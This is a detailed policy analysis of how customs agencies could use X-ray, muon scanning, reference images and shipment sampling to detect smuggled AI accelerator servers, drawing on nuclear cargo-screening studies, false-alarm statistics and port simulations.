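- Code 8471.50.0150 covers certain processing units for computers. CBP assigned it to a complete GB300 NVL72 rack in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). It had already assigned the same code to a gaming PC 27 centimeters long in *The tariff classification of a gaming personal computer (PC) from China* (2021), and later assigned it to a small motherboard in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).
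- Code 8473.30.5100 covers certain computer parts and accessories. CBP assigned it to a rack-mounted accelerator from the company SambaNova in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), and to an external graphics unit in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025).
- Code 8473.30.1180 covers circuit boards for computers, including boards that draw images on a screen. Judge Wang (2026), in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, ruled that it also covers an NVIDIA board for mining cryptocurrency. The board carries a GA-100 chip, the design behind NVIDIA's A100 accelerator.

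The codes also don't show how many accelerators a declared unit contains. CBP's ruling on the GB300 rack puts both the full rack and a single compute tray under 8471.50, so one "unit" in this category could contain four accelerators or 72.

These codes reveal little about performance. For example, in January 2026 the US imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips and products that contain them (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). According to CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), the affected goods fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but so do many exempt goods.

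The duty applies only to chips within two narrow ranges of processing performance and memory bandwidth. One range covers chips with a total processing performance of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. Importers must therefore declare an additional code, which depends on the chip's performance and sometimes on its intended use. The export controls are separate from the duty but also depend on performance, which an X-ray image cannot measure.

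Coarse codes also make it harder to train software. Customs agencies hold large archives of scans paired with declared codes, which Rogers and colleagues consider ideal training material. But a network trained with only these codes as labels would learn to recognize computers and computer parts in general. To teach it to recognize accelerators, someone would have to label the images by product.

### Checking the number and the exact model

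There appear to be no published error rates for counting servers or accelerators in cargo images, but the software would have to be very accurate to avoid flagging many correctly declared shipments. Eight servers with eight accelerators each contain 64 large heat sinks. If a program recognized each heat sink correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one error in 47 percent of scans and flag almost half of correctly declared shipments. With 99.9 percent accuracy per heat sink, it would still flag about 6 percent.

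Counting whole servers is easier. With 99 percent accuracy per server, the program would get all eight right in 92 percent of scans. It could also use the product's known layout. If it found only seven heat sinks where there are usually two rows of four, it could re-examine the eighth position before raising an alarm.

Checking the exact model is a different problem, because two products can look the same but perform differently. When the mining boards in the Atlas Power case arrived in the United States, they ran more slowly than the buyer expected. NVIDIA then supplied new firmware (software stored on the board), which the buyer installed to reach the speed it wanted. The update would not have changed how the boards looked in a radiograph.

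### Example: a crate declared as eight servers

Suppose a shipper declares that a large crate holds eight DGX B300 servers, with 64 accelerators in total. The servers stand in a single layer, two across and four along, each in its normal packaging. A scanner images the crate from above, and a scale weighs it.

The table compares a correctly declared shipment with four falsely declared ones. It uses the earlier weights and dimensions and the attenuation of iron at 5 MeV, and ignores the outer crate. Three figures are assumptions: the ordinary server weighs 25 kilograms, an empty server shell weighs 40 kilograms, and the weaker chips reduce a server's weight by 2 percent, as in Lenovo's comparison of H200 and B200 servers.

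| Contents | Total weight (kg) | Share of the beam that passes through an affected position |
|---|---|---|
| Eight servers, as declared | 1,661 | 26% |
| One server missing, with its box still in place | 1,493 | 86% |
| One server replaced by an ordinary one | 1,518 | 68% |
| Weaker chips in all eight servers | 1,634 | 27% |
| Eight empty shells | 637 | 65% |

A missing server is easy to detect. The empty position lets through more than three times as much of the beam as the occupied ones, and the crate is 10 percent too light. An officer doesn't need a reference image, because the seven remaining servers show what the eighth should look like.

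The ordinary server in the table would also stand out, because it is thinner and shorter than a DGX B300 and has one or two large heat sinks instead of eight. A larger ordinary server could be closer to a DGX B300 in size and weight. The officer would then have to rely on the internal layout, which a view from above should show if the scanner is sharp enough.

If all eight servers contain a weaker chip in the same chassis, the scan will probably match the declaration, because the servers look like one another and like the genuine product. The small difference in brightness could easily come from the packing or the scanner. Weight may not help, since H100 and H200 servers can weigh the same. Inspectors would have to open a server or power it on to detect the substitution.

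Eight empty shells also look alike, so comparing them with one another would not reveal that they are empty. Comparing them with a genuine server would, because they have no heat sinks and let through more than twice as much of the beam. The crate would also be about a metric ton too light. Ballast could correct the weight, but the image would still look wrong unless the ballast reproduced the layout of the missing parts. How well a scan would expose the dummy servers alleged in the 2026 Super Micro indictment depends on what was inside them.

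### What would improve the comparison

The example shows the value of a reference image, a scan of a genuine product that inspectors can compare with the shipment. From 2013 to 2017, a European research project called ACXIS tried to build a collection of such images for customs. *Improving customs' border control by creating a reference database of cargo inspection* describes the goal as a database of legal and illegal cargo that works with scanners from any manufacturer. *ACXIS*, a project poster from the Swiss research institute Empa, lists software to recognize textures and shapes, detect discrepancies and estimate weight.

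*Creating a reference database of cargo inspection X-ray images* describes how the project created some of its references from CT scans of mock cargo. The same approach would suit servers, because software could use a three-dimensional scan of one genuine unit to calculate how the server should look from any angle. A manufacturer's design files might also work. White and colleagues developed a way to simulate cargo images from computer models of objects, which could provide a reference before a new product first ships.

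A method by Zheng and Elmaghraby is close to the comparison inspectors would need for accelerators. It divides the scan of a vehicle into 64 windows and compares each one with an older scan of the same vehicle. It also searches other parts of the old scan, in case something has moved, and marks a window as anomalous if it finds nothing similar. Rogers and colleagues expect a very high false positive rate, because most changes in a vehicle's contents are innocent. This is less of a concern for servers, since units of the same model should differ very little.

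The packing could still differ, but standard packing would remove much of that variation. In the eight-server example, weaker chips reduce the total weight by about 27 kilograms, while the packaging weighs about 317 kilograms. A 9 percent variation in packaging weight could therefore hide the difference. Standard packing would also keep servers at the same angle and prevent cables or spare parts from covering the heat sinks in the image.

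It would help if the declaration stated where each server stood, because an object's apparent size depends on its distance from the X-ray source. In the downward-looking scanner that Katz and colleagues simulated, a server just under the container's roof would look about 46 percent wider than one on the floor (calculated from the scanner's dimensions). Software could use the declared positions to correct for this difference and to search for each server in the right part of the image.

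Declared weights are useful only if inspectors can weigh the cargo accurately. Ogorodnikov and colleagues claim that their dual-energy system can estimate an object's mass from its image to within 10 percent. For the eight-server crate, that is about 166 kilograms, almost exactly the mass of one server, so inspectors would do better to weigh the crate on a scale. The image could then show whether the weight is in the right places.

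References must also work on different scanners. When Rogers and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no researchers who had tested an algorithm on images from more than one type of scanner. The World Customs Organization has since developed a common file format, which Indian Customs is now introducing on its equipment. But a common format cannot correct for differences in beam energy or viewing angle, so inspectors might need a separate reference for each type of scanner.

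### The objection that reference images reveal designs

Manufacturers could object to a shared library of reference images because it would show customs agencies, and possibly competitors, how their products are built. The sensitivity depends on the product and the resolution. A radiograph with 5-millimeter pixels shows little about a server that a buyer couldn't learn by removing the lid. A detailed CT scan of an unreleased product would be far more sensitive.

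Seven customs administrations, including the Dutch and American ones, began working together on image recognition in November 2022. In 2023, Dutch Customs said the partners still had to settle, among other questions, how restricted their labeled images were and how to share them securely.

One reply is that nobody has to see the images, because a sealed computer could hold the reference, compare it with the new scan and output only "match" or "no match". Jassim reports a second model that already gives this kind of output, sorting scans into the two groups with 98.4 percent accuracy. But about 90 percent of the images belonged to the "match" group, so a program that labelled every scan "match" would have been right 90 percent of the time.

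If the images were hidden, inspectors would have to trust that the reference came from a genuine product and that nobody had altered the software. They would also lose a safeguard of the Indian system, in which an officer studies the image and can notice something the models missed. A "no match" result would not show what was wrong, so staff might have to open the crate, which could reveal more of the design than the image would have.

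## Shielded cargo and detecting the shield itself

Thick metal around the goods would block too much of the beam for an officer to compare the image with the declaration. For nuclear cargo, Katz argues that such a shield would itself reveal the smuggling. Customs can therefore use a dense-region alarm, which flags any container whose image has an area too dense to see through or unusually dense for cargo. Staff then open the container.

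### Why a nuclear smuggler needs a shield

Ports search for nuclear material mainly with radiation portal monitors, which detect radiation from cargo. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (Aloise and Caldwell, 2010), a GAO statement to the US Senate, reports more than 1,400 of these monitors at US ports of entry. They can detect certain nuclear materials only if the material has little or no shielding, so smugglers have a strong reason to add some. But shielding can make the material easier to find with X-rays. *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (Medalia, 2010) explains that lead around nuclear material makes the suspicious area in a radiograph larger.

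Hiding nuclear material completely would take 40 centimeters of solid iron. Katz expects few legitimate shipments to contain a mass that thick, because companies that ship many tons of metal usually spread it across the container floor in smaller pieces. At the weight limit of 27 metric tons, solid steel would fill only 5 percent of a 12-meter container (calculated from his dimensions). Katz told Medalia that a container of lead would also be mostly empty, so a quick look inside would be enough to check it. Medalia replied that the real concern is nuclear material hidden among other cargo, which a quick look would not find.

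The United States tried to build a scanner for this task, the Cargo Advanced Automated Radiography System. *Radiation Protection and Measurement Issues Related to Cargo Scanning*, a commentary from the US radiation protection council (NCRP), says the system was meant to find elements with atomic numbers above 72, which could be either nuclear material or the shield around it. In December 2007, the government dropped its plans to buy the scanners. Aloise and Caldwell report that the scanners would not have fit in the main inspection lanes and that the detection software was not ready. By 2010, the program had cost about $113 million.

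Such a scanner would have done little to detect hidden accelerators, because both the hardware and a steel shield around it consist mostly of much lighter elements. A rule that flags any large, dense area, whatever it is made of, would also catch the steel.

### A test on 122,500 containers

The rule is practical only if ordinary cargo rarely looks like a shield. *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (Henderson, 2019) tested this on 122,500 radiographs of containers that entered a European port by rail. About half the containers were 6 meters long and half were 12 meters, and about 20 percent were empty. The scanner's X-rays had a maximum energy of 6 MeV and could penetrate about 30 centimeters of steel.

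The analysis had four steps:

1. Henderson converted the brightness of each pixel, which covered about 5 millimeters of the container, into a steel equivalent.
2. He chose a threshold, such as 25.6 centimeters of steel, and marked every pixel above it.
3. Software joined marked pixels that shared an edge into regions. It measured the area of each region and its effective radius, which is the radius of the largest circle around the region's center that fits inside a rectangle drawn around the region.
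4. He counted the containers with at least one region as large as a simulated nuclear object would produce.

He assumed that none of the containers held a nuclear threat, so every match was a false alarm.

What the software marks depends heavily on the threshold. In one container, the stacks of pallets had an average steel equivalent of about 20.5 centimeters. With a threshold of 19.5 centimeters, the software marked whole pallets. At 25.6 centimeters, it marked only specks about a centimeter across, and it clearly identified a simulated plutonium weapon that Henderson inserted into the image.

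The table gives the share of innocent containers that had a region at least as large as the test object. Size is measured by effective radius for the first figure in each pair and by area for the second. A critical mass is the amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

| Simulated object | Threshold (cm of steel) | 6-meter containers flagged | 12-meter containers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
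| 100 cm³ sample of nuclear material | 15.6 | 90% / 100% | 60% / 100% |
| Plutonium sphere, just under a critical mass | 21.2 | 41% / 40% | 10% / 10% |
| Highly enriched uranium sphere, just under a critical mass | 25.6 | 1.5% / 2.5% | 0.9% / 1.7% |
| Core of a plutonium weapon | 25.6 | 1.2% / 2.1% | 0.9% / 1.7% |
| Core of a uranium weapon | 25.6 | 0.9% / 1.9% | 0.8% / 1.7% |
| Hollow lead shell, 3 cm thick | 21.2 | 15% / 25% | 1.1% / 2.1% |
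| Hollow lead shell, 9 cm thick | 25.6 | 0.8% / 1.7% | 0.8% / 1.6% |

Large, very dense objects are rare in this traffic. A search for them would flag about 0.8 to 2.5 percent of innocent containers, compared with 60 to 100 percent for the small sample. These rates are within the 3 percent that security schemes typically aim for, according to Henderson, but well above the 0.1 percent that Katz wanted. All the rates based on area also exceed his upper limit of 1 percent. Shorter containers raise more alarms because they can carry almost as much weight as longer ones in half the space.

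Some of the false alarms came from the containers. In about 0.7 percent of containers of either size, the largest dense region was a part of the steel frame that the software should have cropped out, with an effective radius of about 55 centimeters. Henderson suggests that ignoring the frames could bring the false positive rate below 1 percent for the larger objects. For the thickest lead shell, subtracting these alarms from the radius-based rates would leave about 0.1 percent, although this is a rough figure because the 0.7 percent is rounded.

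Henderson cautions that the results apply only to this stream of cargo. A port near a mine might handle many containers of dense ore, which would set off the alarm constantly. He also simulated the nuclear objects instead of scanning real ones, although his model of the scanner agreed with its known performance to within about a centimeter of steel.

The rule also needs a powerful scanner. Henderson notes that many of the US radiographs came from gamma-ray machines that can penetrate no more than about 17 centimeters of steel. Such a machine can't use a threshold of 25.6 centimeters, because all thicknesses above 17 centimeters look equally black. Even at a threshold of 21.2 centimeters, about one in seven of the shorter containers had a region as wide as the thin lead shell. At 17 centimeters, the share would probably be higher.

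### How much steel would hide accelerators

A closed steel box with walls 15 centimeters thick puts 30 centimeters of steel in the path of a ray through its middle, about the limit of Henderson's scanner. Against the most powerful scanners, which can see through about 40 centimeters, the walls would have to be 20 centimeters thick. The table shows how much these boxes would weigh. (The figures are calculations from the dimensions given earlier, with no room for packing and a steel density of 7.85 grams per cubic centimeter.)

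| Contents | Weight of contents | Box with 15 cm walls | Box with 20 cm walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 loose accelerator cards | 83 kg | 2.5 metric tons | 4.0 metric tons |
| DGX B300 server (8 accelerators) | 168 kg | 4.0 metric tons | 6.1 metric tons |
| GB300 rack (72 accelerators) | 1,497 kg | 13.5 metric tons | 19.5 metric tons |

Even the thinner box weighs about 24 times as much as the server inside it. Seen from the side, its shadow would be 74 centimeters high and 120 wide, almost 12 times the area of the largest test object in Henderson's study. The software would easily find it. The box around an upright rack would be 259 centimeters tall, more than the 2.4 meters Katz gives for the inside of a container.

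A container could carry only six of the boxed servers, or 48 accelerators, before reaching its weight limit. By the earlier estimate, a 6-meter container could hold 240 accelerators in ordinary packaging and still weigh far less.

The weight limit also prevents anyone from making a whole 12-meter container opaque. Spread evenly over the side of the container, the maximum load of 27 metric tons is equivalent to about 12 centimeters of steel. Covering the whole side with 30 centimeters would take 68 metric tons. At most 40 percent of the side could therefore be opaque to a scanner like Henderson's, and the rest of the container would have to be practically empty. A 6-meter container has the same weight limit but half the area, so up to 80 percent of its side could be opaque. In that case, an officer could no longer rely on the contrast between a dark block and an otherwise transparent container.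 (These calculations ignore the container's own walls.)

A thinner shield might not set off the alarm, but it would let part of the beam through. Henderson's threshold of 25.6 centimeters is less than the thickness his scanner can penetrate, so the alarm sounds before the image is lost. Just below the threshold, the image would be noisy. An officer might still make out the outline of a server, which covers thousands of pixels, but would find it harder to count the heat sinks.

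Shields would be harder to detect in air cargo. The low-energy scanners common there would show the denser parts of a server as black even without a shield, so dark patches would be normal in honest shipments and give an officer little reason to open one. Because most accelerators travel by air, officers could use dark patches to detect shields in most of the trade only if airports had high-energy scanners.

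### Legal cargo that looks like a shield

Ordinary machinery can also block the view. In Katz's simulation, two of the iron spheres representing engine blocks, if lined up with the beam, would absorb as much of it as 40 centimeters of solid iron would. A tilted beam or a second view can often separate the two spheres, while a single solid mass would look dense from every side.

Smugglers have also hidden drugs inside metal goods that are supposed to be dense. FreightWaves' *Service Announcements* describes a case in El Paso, Texas, where an X-ray revealed a dense area in six large cable spools on a truck, and a drug-sniffing dog also gave an alert. Officers needed more than 12 hours to cut open the metal compartments inside the spools and remove the marijuana.

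Decision Sciences cites a similar case, marijuana in metal rolls, as a success for its muon scanner. *How Muon Tomography can fit into the Customs data ecosystem* (Davies, 2024), an article from the company, places the seizure at the Mariposa border crossing in Arizona. The Gila Herald carried CBP's account of what appears to be the same seizure, in which a dog alerted officers to the drugs, so it is unclear how much the muon image contributed to the discovery.

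In both cases, a legal shipment of the same goods could also have produced a dark image. A rule to open everything X-rays can't penetrate would have caught the drugs, but officers would also have had to cut into legal spools and rolls. The dogs gave officers a specific reason to open these two shipments. A dog trained to find narcotics would not react to accelerators, so officers would need some other way to decide which dense shipments to open.

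The declaration can help, since a black rectangle is much more suspicious in a container declared as furniture than in a load of steel parts. Henderson suggests software could also consider the dense region's shape and position in the container. In his images, cargo was densest on average near the floor, so a large dense mass near the roof would be unusual.

### Using muons to resolve an alarm

Muons are an obvious choice for examining a region that X-rays can't penetrate. Muon scanning is slow, but Medalia considers a scan of several minutes acceptable for a second check because unloading the container would take much longer.

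There were early doubts that a few minutes would be enough for a muon scan. Medalia cites a 2008 report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which warned that imaging a cubic foot of iron could take several hours. When US officials examined Decision Sciences' prototype in January 2010, they found that the software for forming images and detecting heavy metals was seriously unstable. The company said it had since made improvements, and Davies says its scanners can now form an image in as little as 30 seconds. He estimates that a scanner costs about twice as much to buy as a high-energy X-ray system but less to maintain.

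The easiest thing to show about a steel box around a server would be that it is hollow. The box with 15-centimeter walls is 74 centimeters high. A solid steel block of the same height would be about 40 radiation lengths thick for a muon traveling straight down. The top and bottom of the box total only 16, and the server adds about 2.3. The mean squared deflection of muons passing through the box would therefore be less than half that for the solid block. Ideal detectors could reveal this difference in well under a minute.

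Finding out whether the box is empty would be harder. The server would raise the mean squared deflection by about 14 percent, which ideal detectors could measure in a minute. But an extra 2 centimeters of steel in the top and bottom walls would have almost the same effect, so inspectors would have to know the thickness of the walls. (These are calculations from the radiation lengths given earlier, and they ignore the energy that muons lose in the steel.)

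Muons could therefore help to clear shipments of solid metal, such as ingots and thick bars. Engines, pumps and gearboxes contain hollow spaces, so a hollow would not prove that a shipment was suspicious. But a hollow in goods declared as solid metal would be a good reason to open them.

Simulations suggest that muon scanning works best when the hidden object is denser than its surroundings. Georgadze simulated a container with 166 steel pipes, each 5 meters long, and hid three 10-centimeter cubes of nuclear material inside them. Judging by their dimensions, the pipes would weigh about 31 metric tons, slightly more than Katz's weight limit. Software located all three cubes after one minute of simulated muon exposure. A server would not stand out among the pipes, because it deflects muons much less than the same thickness of steel does.

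The recent tests on tanks of liquid also involved metal in lighter surroundings. In *From Simulation to Real Scans*, Bueno Rodriguez, Hrytsiuk and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to reproduce scans of harmless tanks, so that it would make visible errors where something unusual appeared. They used these errors to locate a bundle of three handguns in all six real scans they present.

But the false positive rates were high. In simulated tests, Bueno Rodriguez and colleagues set the system to catch 95 percent of the horizontal slices that contained part of a gun. With their better scoring method for this test, it also flagged about 20 percent of harmless slices when the container held one tank, and 31 to 38 percent when it held two. These rates are for single slices, and a container consists of many. The researchers could not measure the false positive rate for whole containers because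 they had no real scans of harmless cargo.

Muon scanning is more likely to reduce the number of containers staff have to open than to replace opening them. Even a clear muon image of a box's interior would probably show only that it held something of moderate density, so staff would still have to look inside to identify accelerators.

### Why accelerators can travel without a shield

The nuclear argument depends on portal monitors as well as radiographs. Henderson found that searching radiographs for the plutonium sphere would flag 10 to 41 percent of innocent containers, which is unworkable, but he expects the monitors to detect an unshielded sphere from its neutrons.

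Accelerators would not set off a portal monitor, so a smuggler has no such reason to shield them. Most of them are not dense enough to set off an X-ray alarm either. Even three packaged DGX B300s in a row come to only about 16 centimeters of steel, well below the threshold of 25.6. Full racks are an exception, because two GB300 racks, one behind the other, would come to about 28 centimeters from front to back. (These figures again treat the hardware as uniform blocks.)

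The closest nuclear comparison to an accelerator server is the 100-cubic-centimeter sample, which Henderson could not distinguish from ordinary cargo by density and size. The server is larger but resembles many legal products. Someone who ships it under a false description, such as an ordinary computer, doesn't need to hide it from the beam. The officer would see electronics, as declared, and the dense-region alarm would not go off.

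A shield and a false description therefore call for different checks. The alarm can catch accelerators inside enough steel to block the scanner, however they are declared, but not accelerators that are visible in the image and declared as a similar product. Detecting those would require recognizing the product's internal layout in the image or finding other evidence, such as an unusual buyer or price.

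The alarm still limits which false descriptions can work, because a smuggler who can't block the beam without attracting attention needs a description that fits the scan. Servers declared as clothing would appear as dense, regular blocks in a load that should be light and fairly even, and an officer or a program could notice the mismatch. The hardest cases would be those where the declared goods are also electronics, which is where customs categories help least.

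Inspectors could apply a stricter rule to declared shipments of accelerators and require the whole shipment to be transparent to the scanner. Servers don't need thick steel around them, and these shipments would be few enough for inspectors to open every one with an unexplained dark area. The rule would have to allow for racks, which can block a weaker scanner when they stand in rows. Inspectors could avoid this by scanning one row at a time.

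## False alarms, scanning speed and the number of containers

Declared accelerator shipments are few, but a search for undeclared accelerators has to include ordinary cargo. Scanners must then work as fast as the cranes move containers, and even a small false positive rate can fill a port with containers awaiting inspection.

### How fast a port can scan

A crane that moves one container every 75 seconds handles 48 an hour. Katz concludes that a scan of up to about 60 seconds would not slow the crane, because the container could pass through the scanner on its way from the crane. X-ray truck portals meet this limit, and one that scans 150 vehicles an hour could serve three cranes. Muon scanners meet the limit in some simulations, but most tests with real equipment took much longer.

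Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2011), in *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports*, simulated inspections at two of the world's largest container terminals. Using a month of records covering more than 900,000 containers, they added an imaginary inspection station and counted the containers that would have missed their ship.

The first model covered an existing US program, in which officers select suspicious containers and trucks take them to a central station with a 9 MeV X-ray machine. An inspection took 20 minutes on average, including the time for the driver to position the truck, walk away and return, so one station could handle about 72 containers a day. At the first terminal, inspecting 4 percent of US-bound containers caused almost no delays. At 5 percent, 16 percent of the inspected containers missed their ship, and at 7 percent almost all of them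 did. The second terminal had more US-bound traffic, and its station was overwhelmed at 2 percent.

Bakshi and colleagues then tried a faster scheme. On arrival, every container spent 25 seconds passing through a radiation detector and a medium-energy X-ray portal, and only those that set off an alarm had a slower second scan. With nine pairs of portals at the first terminal, the average queue was less than one container, although 145 trucks were waiting at the gate at the busiest moment. About 2,500 containers missed their departure. All of them had spent less than six hours at the terminal, and none was bound for the United States.

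The faster scheme depends on software that can judge the images without an officer and raise an X-ray alarm for only 1 percent of containers. In pilot projects at real ports, officers judged the images, and each scan took three to five minutes. If an officer were needed for all of that time, the 500 to 600 containers that arrive at each terminal every hour would keep 25 to 50 officers busy around the clock.

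The second scan would also be less useful for accelerators. It would probably show the same electronics as the first, so staff would have to open most of the flagged containers.

### What opening a container involves

At US land borders, according to GAO, officers in secondary inspection may question the driver, look into hidden spaces with a video probe, measure the density of panels or bring in a dog. If they are still suspicious, they can unload the cargo and drill into the vehicle or take it apart.

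At a seaport, a truck first takes the container to an examination station. At Long Beach, California, according to the customs broker Precision Inc., workers unload the whole container, open the cargo for the officers, then repack and reseal it. Importers pay for this. CBP's *Correction to TIN# 68709913*, a notice about a station that serves the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, lists $647 for unloading a 40-foot container and a $500 facility charge, for a total of $1,147 before trucking. The operator has asked to raise both fees by 4 percent.

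The company Precision estimates that a full examination adds 5 to 7 business days, or more in busy periods. The freight forwarder Flexport gives a range of 7 to 30 days. Both are company estimates, not official statistics.

For accelerators, the delay could cost more than the fees. Bakshi and colleagues assume that private shipping companies pay 7.2 percent a year for capital. At that rate, holding a $4 million rack for a week would cost about $5,500. Unpacking also risks damaging fragile hardware, but it lets officers read labels and serial numbers.

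### Why most alarms would be false

The limits on false positives, from the 0.1 percent that Katz prefers to the 3 percent that Henderson cites, reflect how much disruption a port can tolerate. Henderson adds that other intelligence might allow a higher rate, but probably no more than a few percent. Even at a tolerable rate, almost all alarms may be false if smuggling is rare.

The table shows this for two invented cases. In the first, customs scans 10 million containers a year, of which 100 hold illicit accelerators. In the second, officers use the route and declared type of goods to select 20,000 shipments, of which 50 are illicit. Both cases assume that the scanner detects 90 percent of illicit shipments, which is generous for accelerators declared as other electronics.

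| Shipments scanned | False positive rate | Illicit shipments found | False alarms | Alarms per illicit shipment found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3% | 90 | 300,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 million | 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 112 |
| 20,000 selected | 1% | 45 | 200 | 5 |
| 20,000 selected | 0.1% | 45 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 20,000 selected | 20% | 45 | 3,990 | 90 |

If customs scanned everything with a false positive rate of 1 percent, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Officers who find nothing in hundreds of containers in a row may stop taking the alarms seriously. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would still leave more than 100 alarms for each real one.

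Selecting which shipments to scan helps more than improving the scanner. One shipment in 400 is illicit in the second case, compared with one in 100,000 in the first. As a result, about one alarm in five is real even at a false positive rate of 1 percent. However, the 50 illicit shipments outside the selected group are never scanned.

Selection can also raise the false positive rate. Officers looking for accelerators would mostly select electronics, the goods a scanner is most likely to confuse with accelerators. A program that flags 1 percent of general cargo might flag far more of these electronics. If it flagged 20 percent of them, it would be almost as inefficient as scanning everything and flagging 0.1 percent.

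Drug searches give a rough idea of real base rates. GAO reports that the multi-energy portals for commercial vehicles contributed to 34 seizures between May 2024 and May 2025. Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*, a GAO statement to Congress, reports that the share of commercial vehicles that CBP scans at land borders rose from 16 to 27 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, as the agency brought new portals into use. With 13 million commercial vehicles a year, that increase amounts to about 1.4 million extra scans. If the portals made all of them, there was about one seizure for every 42,000 scans. (This is a rough calculation, and it leaves out any drugs that officers missed.)

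Scanning only selected shipments also costs far less. Bakshi and colleagues put the cost of a slow, high-energy inspection at about $109 per container. At that price and a false positive rate of 1 percent, scanning the 20,000 selected shipments and opening those flagged would cost about $2.5 million, or $55,000 for each illicit shipment found. That is little compared with the value of one rack. Scanning 10 million containers the same way would cost $1.1 billion, plus $115 million for the openings. Drive-through portals would cost roughly a tenth as much per scan but would not reduce false alarms.

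Scanning speed is not a serious obstacle to checking declared shipments, because there are few enough accelerators to scan them all. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would fill about 280,000 racks of 72. An air cargo scanner that handles 30 pallets an hour, running continuously, could image that many racks in about 13 months, with one rack per pallet. If the chips traveled in crates of eight instead, ten such scanners would need about a year. Airports might need more powerful scanners for racks, however.

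### Scanning a random sample

Scanning a random sample can catch someone who smuggles repeatedly. Let f be the share of shipments that officers scan and d the probability that a scan exposes an illicit shipment. Officers then catch any one illicit shipment with probability fd, and it gets through with probability 1 − fd. If the shipments are independent of one another, the probability of catching at least one of n is:

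P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 5 percent of shipments are scanned and scans detect 90 percent of violations, the chance of catching at least one of 20 illicit shipments is about 60 percent. The table gives other combinations. The 27 percent scanning rate is the share of commercial vehicles that CBP scanned in 2024, and the detection rates are assumptions.

| Share scanned | Detection rate | 5 shipments | 20 shipments | 100 shipments |
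|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 21% | 60% | 99% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 27% | 90% | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 27% | 20% | 24% | 67% | 99.6% |

In the 60 percent example, officers would intercept an average of 0.9 shipments out of 20, and about 19 would still arrive. The main benefit of catching one would come from the investigation that follows, if it identified the buyer and traced the earlier shipments.

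Whether sampling deters smuggling depends on what the smuggler stands to lose. Suppose that officers catch 4.5 percent of illicit shipments, as in the same example, that seizure of the goods is the only penalty, and that the smuggler cares only about average profit. Smuggling would still be profitable on average if the buyer paid at least 5 percent more than the goods cost. At a markup of 50 percent, removing the expected profit would take an additional penalty of almost ten times the cost of the goods. Sampling should therefore deter an established company, which could lose its export licenses or see its managers prosecuted, more than a shell company with little to lose. A government that wanted the chips for strategic reasons might accept the losses.

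The formula also assumes that each shipment has an independent chance of detection. If a smuggler disguises every shipment in the same way, the scanner may detect all of them or none. In the earlier example, scanning ten shipments, each with a 20 percent chance of detection, gave an 89 percent chance of exposing at least one. If the scanner can instead recognize one disguise in five, and all ten shipments use the same disguise, the chance is only 20 percent, and scanning more shipments would not raise it.

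The choice of shipments may not be random either. CBP runs a program that reduces inspections for companies that meet certain security standards. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that 480 participants were involved in about 2,200 security incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, including some with narcotics or other prohibited cargo. The real f for a participating company's shipments could be well below the published average. Choosing some shipments at random from every group would keep the chance of inspection above zero for everyone.

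Dependence can also help the authorities, because after one find, officers can scan everything from the same shipper, which raises the chance of catching the rest.

### The US plan to scan every container

The United States has tried to avoid sampling by requiring in law that every incoming sea container be scanned. The requirement is in U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, which Congress enacted in 2006 and rewrote in 2007. The original version called for full deployment only once the Secretary of Homeland Security found that the scanners met several conditions, including a low enough false alarm rate. The 2007 version set a date, July 1, 2012, from which no container loaded on a ship at a foreign port could enter the United States unless it had been scanned there with both an imaging system and a radiation detector.

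The law also lets the secretary postpone the date by two years at a time if at least two of six conditions apply. Three of these are that available scanners raise too many false alarms, that using them would significantly affect trade, and that they do not automatically notify staff of suspicious cargo.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *GAO* (2009), a trade press article, reports GAO's finding that the larger ports in the program had never kept their scanning rate above 5 percent. GAO also noted that CBP had not done a cost-benefit analysis and that the Department of Homeland Security was already planning a blanket extension for all foreign ports.

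Secretary Janet Napolitano announced the first extension in May 2012. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, she wrote that the requirement would harm trade and that foreign ports lacked the space for efficient scanning. SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended* reports that her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in 2014 and called compliance "highly improbable". A third extension moved the deadline to 2018.

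Cost is a further obstacle. *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, a 2016 Congressional Budget Office study, estimated that equipping all 453 foreign ports that load US-bound containers to scan them would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. CBP's existing practice of imaging about 5 percent of containers would cost about $1.3 billion over the same period. Imaging every container on arrival in the United States would add only $4 billion to $8 billion. A nuclear weapon could then explode in a US port before anyone had scanned it, but AI accelerators pose no such danger.

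Some members of Congress rejected the department's reasons. Janice Hahn, who represented the district that includes the Port of Long Beach, said existing technology could scan every container without slowing commerce, according to FreightWaves. The simulation by Bakshi and colleagues supports her on the speed of the portals, provided software can read the images. But more than 100 countries would also have to agree, which the simulation does not address. Henderson lists limited cooperation from foreign governments among the main reasons for the slow progress.

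The failed Cargo Advanced Automated Radiography System shows how much cargo scanning depends on software. Its developer, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, expected to spend up to $1.5 billion on scanners that would find shielded nuclear material automatically. It signed contracts in September 2006 and planned to start production in August 2008. Aloise and Caldwell report that the office had hardly discussed these plans with CBP, whose officers would have to use the scanners. When the two agencies finally met, CBP said it did not want the scanners, partly because they would cause significant delays.

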